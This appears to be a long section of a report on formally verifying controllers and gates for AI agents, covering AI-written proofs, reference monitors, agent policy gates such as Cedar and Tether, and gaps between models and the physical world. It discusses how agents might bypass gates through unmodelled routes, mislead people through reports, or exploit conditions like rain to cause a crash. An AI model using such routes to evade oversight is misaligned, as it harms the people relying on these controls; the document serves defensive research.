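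The differences between the languages have more to do with tools than with intelligence. In Dafny an automatic solver does most of the reasoning, so the author only has to supply hints such as invariants. In Lean the author usually has to do much more. In Verus the author must also deal with the limits of machine arithmetic. Dafny's ordinary integers can grow without limit, so the first version of the payment gate is correct there, while Verus would reject it for the 32-bit fault. Dafny's drawback is that its trusted base includes the solver, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Moon and Varshney accepted that drawback when they verified their agent framework.

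On the easier task of adding proofs to existing Dafny programs, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single AI about a year later. Work in 2026 has moved far beyond programs of 100 lines. Paraskevopoulou had an AI prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. Human experts had spent several months on a closely related stage, and their proof served as a template. The AI's proof took 94.5 hours and is about 6,000 lines long, none of them written by a person.

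The proof of xv6 took 102 days. Even if Kaashoek and Zeldovich had both worked on nothing else, that is less than one person-year, compared with 22 for seL4, a kernel of similar size. The comparison somewhat overstates how much work the AIs saved, because the researchers could use tools and a description of the processor that did not exist when seL4 was verified in 2009. They also designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate steps, and their instructions to the AIs were about three times as long as the paper.

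Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, did the largest project so far. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library random inputs and check for crashes. The researchers turned these tests into specifications. The proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes, whereas a fuzz test can only sample the possible inputs.

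According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 entry points, and each states that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). By Chlipala's argument, such a theorem also rules out inputs that let an attacker run arbitrary code, since an attacker who could do so could also make the program crash.

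The project's proofs are about code for RISC-V, a processor design most users of these libraries don't have, and they assume a simplified model of Linux. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they also don't cover programs that do several things at once, libraries loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware. Proving that a program doesn't crash is also a modest result, since a payment gate could pay out every dollar in the account without crashing. But controllers are much smaller than these libraries. The report gives a typical proof length of 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction, and a payment gate needs perhaps a few dozen instructions.

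Others soon moved on to processors in common use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete program on an ordinary PC processor, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The project was about six weeks old. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the unmodified machine code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service. These properties are much stronger than the absence of crashes. One is that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages.

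Premise 2 therefore looks like the most secure of the six for a small controller. In weeks, a team can probably get a proof that a gate is correct down to its machine code, and the team doesn't need to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

### Small code and short specifications

The controller was originally kept small because proofs took so much labor. At seL4's rate, verifying a program of 100,000 lines would have taken about 250 person-years. If AIs can now prove things about programs of that size, engineers might build larger controllers that do much more.

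A long program doesn't necessarily have a long specification. A fast sorting program can run to thousands of lines, but its specification is one sentence: the output contains the same items as the input, in sorted order. A program that calculates income tax has a specification roughly as long as the tax law. When proofs are easy to produce, long code takes much less work to verify, but a person still has to read the whole specification and decide whether it is right.

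Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, question a popular way of using AIs to verify software. In one case, an engineer at Anthropic had an AI write a formal description of some software and look for proofs about it, which led to 16 sets of corrections. They agree that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run doesn't yet establish that the code is correct. If the AI writes the description, the specification and the proof, the checker confirms only that the three agree. They conclude that the bottleneck has moved from proving to specifying and modelling.

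The proof about Signal has about 6.5 million lines, but people need to read only the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor's instructions that it rests on. At 200 lines an hour, that would take a reviewer 130 hours. Some of this work needs to be done only once, since the description of the processor can serve every program that runs on it, as Leip says of the equivalent part of the PC project. Still, the part that people have to trust is about three times as long as seL4's C code.

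When a specification is too long to judge by reading, people check it by testing. Anthropic and Theorem's project also produced a verified interpreter for part of the Python language, so its specification had to describe what Python programs do. OpenNET reports that the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known oddities. This is good evidence that the specification is right, but it is the same kind of evidence that testing provides for unverified programs.

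Long code can also make the model longer. Leip's program used the standard C library for Linux, which has several versions of each common function and uses the one that suits the processor. The version used to compare two pieces of text had 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while a simpler library on RISC-V uses 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The proof therefore had to describe some very specialised instructions, and it assumes one particular processor. A gate that only adds and compares whole numbers can leave all that out, so its model is shorter and has fewer assumptions for people to get wrong.

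Proofs that take little effort to produce offer one way to shorten what people must read. Chlipala pointed out that a mistaken specification in the middle of a system does no damage if people verify all the layers together. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote detailed specifications for every function in the kernel, but someone who cares only about the `echo` command can ignore them. If one of those specifications were wrong, either the proof of the final theorem would fail or the theorem would still be true. Erbsen's *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components* describes computer engineering as having a long tradition of "building on quicksand", which joining the layers' proofs is meant to end.

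A team could use the same method for a gate with thousands of rules by asking an AI to prove short consequences of the rules, such as "no payment ever goes to a recipient the owner has not approved", and having people review those consequences. If the AI failed to find a proof, it might find a counterexample that exposes a bad rule. This works as long as someone can state in a few lines what all the rules are for. "Never hit the obstacle" is enough for the car, but no one has yet written an equivalent for an agent with access to someone's email, files and bank account.

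## Verified gates for software agents and the no-bypass condition

Premise 3 is that nothing bypasses the program. Researchers have recently proved a good deal about gates for agents that read files, call tools and spend money, but much less about whether agents can bypass those gates.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and worried that a user might write a program to take control of it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a defence called a reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

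1. No program can tamper with it.
2. The computer always invokes it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If the computer skips the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the first and third requirements themselves. Anderson gave the example of a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but suspended that check while most of the operating system was running. Counting the whole operating system as the monitor would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse. Anderson also put little trust in break-in tests, because a system's security is still unknown after experts try to break in and fail.

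An AI agent is in much the same position as the Air Force's malicious user, since it has legitimate access to a computer and can write programs. Telling the AI to behave does not create a reference monitor. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that the AI receives such an instruction in the same input as the untrusted text that the instruction should control, so the text can override it. The check has to be outside the AI and cover every path.

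### A theorem about an agent framework

Moon and Varshney apply this idea to agent frameworks, the software that receives an AI's output and carries out its actions. Their method, containment verification, has five steps:

1. Fix the types of action that the framework accepts. The proof lets the AI return any action of those types.
2. Write an abstract policy. A simple state machine describes what can happen, and a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) defines which steps are acceptable. Here *s* is the state before the step, *a* is the AI's action, *e* is the resulting event (such as reading a file), and *s′* is the state afterwards. A refused action produces an event with no effect.
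3. Prove that every step of the abstract machine satisfies Π, whatever actions the AI chooses. This is a proof by invariant, like the one for the payment gate.
4. Prove that the framework refines the abstract machine. A second, more detailed state machine describes how the framework works. The two machines must start in corresponding states. For each step of the detailed machine, the abstract machine must have a step with the same action, a matching event and a corresponding new state. If the abstract step is acceptable, the detailed one must be too.
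5. Combine the results. For any run of the detailed machine, the refinement supplies an abstract run with the same actions. Every step of the abstract run is acceptable, so every step of the detailed run is as well.

The theorem concerns the events in the model. To conclude anything about the real world, Moon and Varshney also need the no-bypass condition, which they call effect exclusivity. Their proof cannot establish this condition, because whether it holds depends on all the other software on the computer.

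Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. The verified version accepts four types of action and enforces three rules: the agent reads files only inside its workspace folder, calls only approved tools, and takes no more than a set number of steps. A small piece of unverified code turns the AI's text into one of the four types. If that code misreads the text, the guarantee still holds, because the verified part checks the resulting action. Dafny translates the verified program into Python. The theorem does not cover the running Python, so they tested the Python program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

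AIs wrote the specifications, the models and the proofs. The four runs covered two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents before it answers. Dafny checked each proof in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. In some runs, the AI that wrote the rules could not see the framework's code, so it could not simply describe what the code already did.

Each specification also had to be well formed, and two altered versions of it had to fail, one with most of its invariant removed and one with a deliberate modelling error. All the specifications passed these three checks, but one contained a rule that had no effect. The specification template had a list of tool calls but no list of documents. When specifying the agent that looks up documents, an AI that could see the code left the list of tool calls permanently empty. The rule that every call on the list must be approved was therefore always true,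 and nothing restricted which documents the agent read. An AI that could not see the code had recorded documents in the same list, so in its specification the rule applied to them.

Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every such list can become non-empty. That would catch this fault, which was in the model of what the agent does. A person reading only the three rules would probably have missed it, because the rules were worded correctly.

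*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves a similar result for any actions the AI proposes, assuming the gate intercepts every effect and identifies each one correctly. Identifying effects is easy when there are four types of action and much harder when an agent can run any program.

### Cedar and rules about the past

Amazon Web Services (AWS) already sells a gate for agents. A company writes rules in the Cedar language, for example that a customer-service agent may issue refunds below $500. The gate sits between the agent and its tools and blocks every call that no rule permits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises companies to treat the AI as an untrusted actor. The gate became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

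*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a Lean model of Cedar and seven properties the team proved about it. Two of these are that the gate refuses a request if any "forbid" rule applies to it, and that the order of the rules makes no difference. The model has 1,673 lines, while the production code has 15,693 lines of Rust. The team has not proved that the two agree, but it sends both millions of random requests and compares the answers. It found four bugs while working on the model and its proofs, and another 21 through testing. In 2024 the team judged that tools for verifying Rust directly were not ready. Given how much AI-written proofs have improved since then, someone could probably now prove that the production code matches the model.

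Cedar's rules are also unusually easy to analyse. The language has no loops and no memory, so a program can translate two sets of rules into formulas and compare them for every possible request. The translation is also verified, according to *Cedar* (2024). AWS gives the example of a company that refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products, then edits the rule to refuse them only for orders of more than 200. The new rule is more permissive, although the added condition makes it look stricter. The analysis finds that an order for 73 items can now get a discount that the old rule refused.

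Cedar has no memory of earlier actions, so it can limit each payment to 100 dollars but cannot enforce the payment gate's limit on the total. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier actions. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Cedar's formal analysis does not work on sets of rules that use this feature, so for now AWS's customers cannot use it to check rules that limit a total.

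A rule that limits a total can fail when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ describes three transfers of $2,000 that arrive together under a limit of $5,000. A rule that adds up only completed transfers admits all three, because none has completed yet. The rule would refuse the third if it added up requests instead. The payment gate avoids this problem only because it handles one proposal at a time. A gate that handles several at once must count each payment toward the total before carrying it out.

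Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, built a gate that deducts each call from the agent's allowance before the tool runs, so the call counts even if the tool fails. The gate's decision-making code is written in Lean, and the proofs are about the same functions that run, so there is no separate model to compare with the code. However, the proofs assume that the gate handles one call at a time.

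Shivakumar and colleagues also studied what happens when people edit the rules. Suppose an agent may delete files A and B once each. The gate checks the permission for B first, then the one for A, and uses the first that fits. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission, so it can no longer delete B but can delete A a second time, which the original rules forbade. Their program checks whether an edit preserves every sequence of calls that used to work. In a test with 51 edits, it certified all 21 that did and none of the 30 that did not. Passing this check does not make an edit safe, since raising an allowance from one email to two would also pass.

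### When the action is a shell command

Coding agents usually work through a shell, a program that runs any command it receives as text. If the shell were one of PocketFlow's approved tools, the theorem would still hold, because the agent would be calling only approved tools. But one call could read, delete or send any file the shell could access. The rule about the workspace folder would cover only files that the framework itself opened, so the guarantee would be no stronger than the shell's own restrictions.

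Designers can respond by offering a narrower shell. AWS has introduced Strands Box, an agent sandbox that uses Dogwood's rules. Its built-in shell cannot run arbitrary programs. This makes the shell's effects easier to know, but it seriously restricts an agent that needs to test the software it writes.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent run any command but delays its effects. It runs the command on a temporary layer over the file system and holds outgoing network requests. It records the command's system calls (requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or make a connection) and translates them into 11 types of abstract action, such as copying or uploading a file. If the policy permits every action, *Tether* makes the file changes permanent and sends the network requests. Otherwise it discards both. *Kairos* (2026) also delays effects until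 its monitor has checked them, and points out that the monitor must tell the agent about a refusal so that the agent does not carry on as if the action had worked.

Suppose a company treats its inventory as sensitive but lets an agent upload status reports to an outside website. The agent uploads a report, copies the inventory into it, and then proposes the same upload command again. Tether permits the first upload and refuses the second, because copying the inventory also copied its "sensitive" label to the report. A gate that judged each command separately would have to permit both uploads or refuse both.

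With an AI's help, Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that seven invariants of the 24-rule policy hold for action sequences of any length. One is that secret data never leaves the local machine. The proofs cover the abstract actions but not the translation from system calls, where an error could leave a file with the wrong label. To test the translation, the researchers generated sequences of file operations whose correct labels they knew, carried them out in randomly chosen ways, and compared the results with those labels. The translation is also conservative. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as a copy of the first.

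They then replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks and compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, the AI overseer described at the start. They tested auto mode with its usual instructions and also with Tether's policy added to those instructions.

| Overseer | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs interrupted (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode | 91.6% | 9.7% |
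| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Most of Tether's 74 false alarms came from agents that edited protected files without being asked to. Another 17 came from commands, such as a search of every file on the computer, that opened secret files whether or not the agent needed their contents.

The perfect score was on 344 attacks that consisted only of actions Tether can observe and model, and the researchers had used runs from the benchmarks to refine the policy. They also report that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require someone to judge content, which no formal monitor can do. An example is a harmful change to code that the agent has permission to edit. The comparison is good evidence that a formal gate can beat an AI overseer on attacks that the gate's rules can express, but it tells us little about other attacks.

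*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an example of the rest. An agent short of disk space misunderstands a folder's name and deletes a database's only current backups. It has permission to delete them, and the command is ordinary. He and Yu have a panel of AIs vote on each proposal, and their gate checks that the votes are genuine and sufficient. In their tests, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe proposals, compared with 18.5% for a single AI. These are measured error rates, with all the limits described earlier. A simple gate could also have saved the backups, but only if someone had thought to write a rule about them.

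AWS now combines the two approaches. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), its gate can also screen calls for sensitive data and malicious instructions hidden in text. Cedar's proofs do not cover these checks.

### What each design proves

Three designs from 2025 protect agents in other ways. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, has an AI turn the user's request into a short program before the AI reads any untrusted text. An interpreter then runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. AgentSpec is a language for rules that a monitor enforces while the agent runs. In VeriGuard, an AI writes code to check the agent's actions, and a verifier checks that code before anyone uses it. Moon and Varshney distinguish all three from their own work, which verifies the framework that carries out the agent's actions.

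| Design | Proved | Tested or trusted |
|---|---|---|
| PocketFlow with containment verification | Every modelled event obeys the policy, whatever the AI proposes | The running Python; the absence of other routes |
| Cedar | Seven properties of the Lean model | The match between the model and the Rust code; the company's rules |
| Agenra | Properties of the Lean code that checks each call | The Python code around it; the labels on data; the tools |
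| Tether | Seven invariants of the policy | The translation from system calls; the kernel |
| CaMeL | Nothing by computer; the security argument rests on the design | The interpreter; the rules about data |
| AgentSpec | Nothing about the monitor | The monitor and its rules |
| VeriGuard | The checking code meets its stated conditions | Whether the conditions match the user's intentions; the software that runs the code |

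None of these designs comes with a proof that the agent has no other route to the outside world.

### What the no-bypass condition demands

The operating system has to keep the agent's programs away from the gate's memory and from any file or network connection that the gate is supposed to control. A verified gate therefore needs a sandbox, and the kernel that enforces the sandbox becomes part of the trusted base. A verified kernel such as seL4 would reduce what people have to trust, but agents' tools usually expect Linux.

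The designer has to switch off any operating system feature that the gate cannot observe. Tether blocks several ways of moving data that its tracing would miss. Sistla and colleagues also tried a stricter policy that refuses all background programs and database connections, because Tether does not yet model what happens inside them. The stricter policy protects the guarantee but prevents a lot of ordinary work.

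The hardware has to keep programs' memory separate, and Anderson assumed that it did. Running the gate on its own computer would remove the shared memory and leave a network connection as the only link between the gate and the AI.

For networks, the no-bypass condition is probably easier to enforce at the destination than along every route. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a cloud system in which everything an agent might try to change accepts only the gate's credentials. In the payment example, the bank would accept only orders signed with a key that the agent never sees, so an overlooked network connection to the bank would not let the agent bypass the gate. People would need to check a list of accounts and services, which is usually shorter and better documented than a list of every route to them.

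The gate's rules and records also need protection. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes what Dogwood's rules about history require. The gate and all its tools must belong to the same AWS account and region. Each request must carry an identity token through every system it passes, including any that the company runs itself. Limits apply within one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. A company that wants a limit across sessions must therefore have trusted software assign the identifiers or keep the total somewhere else. These requirements are not difficult to meet, but a mistake in any of them can leave a correct rule without the information it needs.

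The tools must do only what their descriptions state. If an address-lookup tool also sends a copy of each request to an outside company, it has an effect that no rule covers. Shivakumar and colleagues assume that the tools meet this requirement, and that the agent can propose calls but cannot change the policy or issue approvals.

Moon and Varshney argue that conditions like these do not weaken as AIs become more capable, unlike assumptions about an AI's motives. This seems only partly right, because a more capable AI cannot create a route that does not exist but is more likely to find one that people overlooked. Defenders can use capable AIs to search for such routes first, and a route they close stays closed unless someone changes the system. An AI overseer also cannot refuse an action it never sees, so the condition is not a reason to prefer one to a verified gate.

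### Text that people read

Suppose the payment agent reports that an invoice for 5,000 dollars is overdue, and the account's owner pays it by hand from another account. The gate's total is still below 100 dollars, but the agent's report has led to a payment of 5,000 dollars. If the report was wrong, the money may be lost, whether the agent lied or made a mistake. A person who reads an agent's output can do things that the agent has no permission to do, so the agent can also affect the world through the text it shows people.

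A designer can meet the no-bypass condition by sending the agent's messages through the gate as well. The gate can then control who receives a message, how many messages the agent sends and whether each follows a fixed form. Neither Moon and Varshney's theorem nor the other proofs described here cover whether a message is true or manipulative.

Program code raises the same difficulty if the company later runs it on a machine that the agent's gate does not control. The code then needs its own gate, just as a program that an agent installs on a remote server does.

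For some jobs, the channel from an AI to people can be very narrow. If an AI that monitors a pump can send only one of eight prepared messages, each message carries at most three bits, and engineers can consider in advance how the staff will respond to each. An AI research assistant cannot work under that restriction, because people use it for the text it writes.

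## Where the mathematical model and the physical world part

A team could prove a car's controller correct down to its machine code, make sure nothing can bypass it, and still see the car crash because the road was wet. Premise 4 is that the model matches the world. Nobody can prove this, because every proof starts from a model. People have to support it with measurements and experience, and so far the evidence is much better for computers than for most of the things they control.

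### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer thought that this gap defeated the whole enterprise. *Program Verification* (1988) concludes that verification, as a completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform, "is not even a theoretical possibility". The argument has three steps:

1. A proof is about abstract objects, such as algorithms.
2. A running program is a physical process, and people can learn how physical things behave only by observing them, which never gives certainty.
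3. Therefore no proof can guarantee, by itself, what a running program will do.

These steps seem right, since a proof about the payment gate can't stop a faulty memory chip from changing `spent` from 60 to 0. But Fetzer also endorsed the stronger conclusion that people had little to gain and much to lose by trying to guarantee programs when no guarantees were available. Many computer scientists responded to the article, often furiously.

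A year later, the logician Jon Barwise tried to resolve the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He accepts that a proof of correctness is a theorem about a model, and that it applies to a real computer only as far as the model fits. But this is true of all applied mathematics, including the calculations engineers use to check whether a bridge will hold, and no one objects to those. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, adds that E = mc² is also a theorem, and it relates to dramatic effects in the real world. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary.

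Barwise considered the models of computers better than most in applied mathematics, because people build computers and understand how they work. A computer's surroundings are much harder to model. Many of the "bugs" in finished programs come from situations that the designers did not anticipate. Barwise wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user, since a good model might have to include the user's beliefs, desires and physical abilities.

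### The braking rule on a wet road

The braking rule lets a car at 20 m/s accelerate if the obstacle is at least 42.8 m away. It assumes that the brakes can slow the car at *b* = 5 m/s². Suppose that rain has reduced this to 3 m/s². With the true value, the rule would require

20²/(2 × 3) + (2/3 + 1)(0.01 + 2) = 66.7 + 3.35 = 70.0 m

A car that gets permission at 42.8 m therefore needs 27 m more than it has, and it hits the obstacle at nearly 13 m/s. The proof is still valid, because the theorem is that the car stops in time *if* its brakes achieve 5 m/s², which they don't on this road.

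The controller never forces the car to accelerate, so an AI that detects the rain can still slow down early. But safety then depends on the AI's caution, which the controller was supposed to make unnecessary.

The usual reply to Fetzer is that the proof still helps, because instead of asking whether the car is safe with any possible AI at the wheel, people can now ask whether the brakes achieve at least 5 m/s², whether the engine stays below 2 m/s², whether the controller runs at least every 0.1 seconds, and whether the distance reading is right. Mechanics can test all of this without knowing anything about the AI. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* argues similarly that proofs about software make assumptions explicit, so developers can concentrate on checking them, by testing or other means.

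Testing also tends to work better on brakes than on programs. Paulson compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. No number of ordinary test drives would rule that out. But if a car brakes well from 20 m/s and from 25 m/s, it will very probably brake well from 22 m/s. Small errors in *b* also have small effects. With brakes of 4.9 m/s² instead of 5, the car would overrun by about 80 cm. The proof therefore lets engineers test physical quantities, which mostly change smoothly, instead of the program, where a sample of tests can easily miss a failure.

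However, the list of assumptions may be incomplete. The quantities *b*, *A* and *ε* appear explicitly in the theorem, but other assumptions are hidden in the form of the equations. In the model, the car slows at the full rate as soon as the controller orders it to brake, but real brakes take time to respond. A delay of 0.2 seconds would add about 4 m to the stopping distance, and because the formula has no term for this delay, someone could easily forget to measure it. The equations also leave out slopes and anything that might run into the road.

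Designers can protect the car by assuming weak brakes, but the car must then keep a longer distance in all weather. To allow for ice, they might set *b* to 1 m/s², and the rule would then require 206 m. Keeping that distance on a dry day would be safe but frustrating, so the only way to strengthen a weak premise 4 is often to weaken premise 6.

### When the model describes a computer

Verified software has a good record where the model covers mostly computers, or surroundings that the designers control. Paris Metro line 14 has run without drivers since 1998. Its builders produced about 86,000 lines of safety-critical code using the B method, in which engineers start from a specification and prove each step towards the finished program. In 1999 the builders reported that neither later testing nor operation up to then had revealed a bug in the proved software.

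This is impressive, but premise 4 is unusually easy to satisfy in a metro. The operator owns the track, chooses the trains and puts doors along the platform edges to keep people off the rails, so the builders could largely make the world fit the model. There was also no capable opponent looking for conditions missing from the model.

The American defence research agency DARPA used a "red team" of professional attackers to test software in its HACMS programme. According to Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter. Experts on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, then applied the tools to that aircraft. In 2013 the red team broke into the helicopter's original software and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked.

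*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer, which handles the camera and the link to the ground. They ran its software in separate compartments on top of the verified seL4 kernel. The camera software, which the engineers expected to have flaws, ran on ordinary Linux in its own compartment. An attacker who took over the camera software could at worst send false data to the mission manager, a program in another compartment that checks the data it receives.

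The red team tried again in February 2017, during a flight with a safety pilot on board. The team had all the code and documentation, and the engineers had given it full control of the camera compartment. The attack disabled some subsystems but did not affect the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls. In 2021, DARPA invited attendees at DEF CON, a hacker conference, to attack the quadcopter. They failed, according to Gernot Heiser (2021), whose research group had helped to protect it.

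This is better evidence for premise 4 than years of operation without incident, because the attackers were looking for anything that the model had missed, but it is still a set of tests. DARPA (2025) reports that its simulated attacks also identified weaknesses that developers could then address. The engineers assumed that nobody could break the encryption, and they left out radio jamming. Only an informal argument linked the theorems about the kernel to the security of the whole helicopter. Most importantly, the proofs concerned which messages could reach which compartment, so they involved no model of wind or rotor blades that could have been wrong.

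In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of the same data on several servers. Each system came with a computer-checked proof. They found 16 bugs by reading the code, introducing random network and file system faults, and checking whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

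| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed because it expected every request to arrive in one piece |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could lead the verifier to accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | A duplicated message could break the expected guarantee that each request takes effect exactly once |
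| The proved protocols | 0 | |

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for bugs in the protocols, the rules that keep the servers in agreement. They also looked at known bugs in mature, unverified systems, and many of those were in the protocols. So the proofs seem to have removed protocol bugs, as intended. Most of the remaining bugs arose where the world differed from the model. For example, Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated in a way that could lose or duplicate messages. An old update that arrived a second time could overwrite a newer one.

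The payment gate could fail in the same way. Suppose it sends the bank an order for 60 dollars and the network delivers the order twice. If the bank carries out both, 120 dollars leave the account while `spent` is 60. Numbering the orders and having the bank ignore repeats would fix this, but somebody has to realise that the model must include the network. Such mistakes are at least concentrated in a small amount of code. The connecting parts in the three systems typically had only a few hundred lines, and a testing tool that Fonseca and colleagues wrote for them detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

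Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) found the same pattern in C compilers. They compiled randomly generated programs with several compilers, compared the results, and reported more than 325 bugs over three years. In CompCert, the verified compiler, they found wrong results only from parts that the proof did not cover. One problem came from the description of the processor. On one type of chip, a certain instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the description omitted this limit, so CompCert sometimes produced a number that didn't fit. After the developers fixed the problems, about six years of computing time revealed no more wrong results. Paulson concludes from such studies that "bugs are not discovered in verified code".

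The developers of verified software still test it. Gerwin Klein, who works on seL4, told Paulson that the team tests the kernel's speed, configurations that the proofs don't cover, and whether the kernel's functions do what users expect.

### When the model describes aircraft

ACAS X warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. Its advice comes from a huge table. A computer produced the table by estimating how aircraft are likely to move and choosing the advice that would make a near collision least likely while limiting needless alerts. The table resembles an AI in that no person chose its individual entries or could check them all by reading.

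Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, examined the table while the system was still in development. For each piece of advice, they worked out the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it will avoid a near collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. They proved these safe regions correct with a theorem prover, then used a program to compare them with the table's advice at 648,591,384,375 points.

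For a pilot who takes three seconds to react, the advice was safe, or no better advice existed, at 97.7% of the points. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, different advice would have been provably safe. In one example, where the pilot reacts at once, a climbing aircraft would pass safely above a descending one. The table's advice is not to climb, so the pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the two aircraft nearly collide. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet. The developers started to improve that estimate several years before the system's planned introduction around 2020.

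The theorem assumes that the sensors are perfect, that neither aircraft turns, and that the other aircraft keeps a constant speed and has no collision avoidance system. A sudden turn by the other aircraft could therefore cause a near collision even from a "safe" point. Some of the 15 billion cases are also false alarms, because the model assumes that the pilot follows the first advice forever, whereas ACAS X can correct it a second later. The study searched the table for faults very thoroughly, but it did not guarantee that aircraft using the table would stay apart.

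Researchers can improve such a model. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, criticise earlier analyses for severely restricting how the other aircraft may fly, and treat the encounter as a game between the two aircraft. As with the brakes, designers face a trade-off, because a model that allows the other aircraft to do more covers more real encounters but counts fewer positions as safe.

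None of these records comes from a system where a capable AI chose the actions. A careful human driver rarely needs the brakes' full strength. An AI rewarded for arriving early might drive at the limit of the braking rule on every trip, and would then depend on the exact value of *b* much more often. If it also wanted to cause a crash, it could wait for rain, when the car may brake less strongly than *b*. A mathematical model that has worked well for years of ordinary use may therefore be less reliable when an AI controls the same machine.

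### Checking the model while the machine runs

Engineers can have a program compare the model with the world during operation. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive such programs automatically from a verified model, with a proof that the checks are correct. Their example is a water tank. Let *x* be the amount of water, *m* the tank's capacity, *f* the flow into the tank (negative if it is draining), and *ε* the longest time between two decisions. The controller may choose any flow for which

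−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

so that the tank can drain by at most one litre per second and can't overflow before the next decision. ModelPlex produces three checks, which it calls monitors:

- The *controller monitor* tests the chosen flow against this inequality before the valves move. It does the job of a gate.
- The *model monitor* compares each measurement with the one before. After *t* seconds, the tank should contain x + ft litres. If a valve has jammed, it won't.
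- The *prediction monitor* works out whether the tank could overflow before the next check if the world departed from the model by up to a stated amount.

If any check fails, the fallback takes over.

The model monitor checks whether two measurements fit the model, meaning that at least one run of the model leads from the first to the second. Searching for such a run while the machine is operating would be too slow, because the model contains differential equations and free choices. The theorem prover therefore reduces the question in advance to a few lines of arithmetic, which a small computer can evaluate at every step.

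A monitor that watches for an overflow detects it too late to prevent it. Watching the invariant is also too late, because once the invariant is false, the proof no longer covers anything the controller does, including its fallback.

An exact comparison would fail constantly, since no sensor or valve is perfect. Mitsch and Platzer therefore also put tolerances into the model. Suppose the sensor may be wrong by up to *u* litres, the real flow into the tank may be up to *d* times the chosen one, and the controller's clock may run slow by a fraction *c*. The limit on the flow becomes

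f ≤ (1 − c)(m − xₛ − u)/(dε)

where xₛ is the measured amount. If the controller decides once a second and the sensor shows room for one more litre, the original limit is 1 litre per second. With a sensor error of 0.1 litres, 10% extra flow and a clock that is 5% slow, it drops to 0.78. The theorem now covers ordinary imperfections, and the tank fills a little more slowly.

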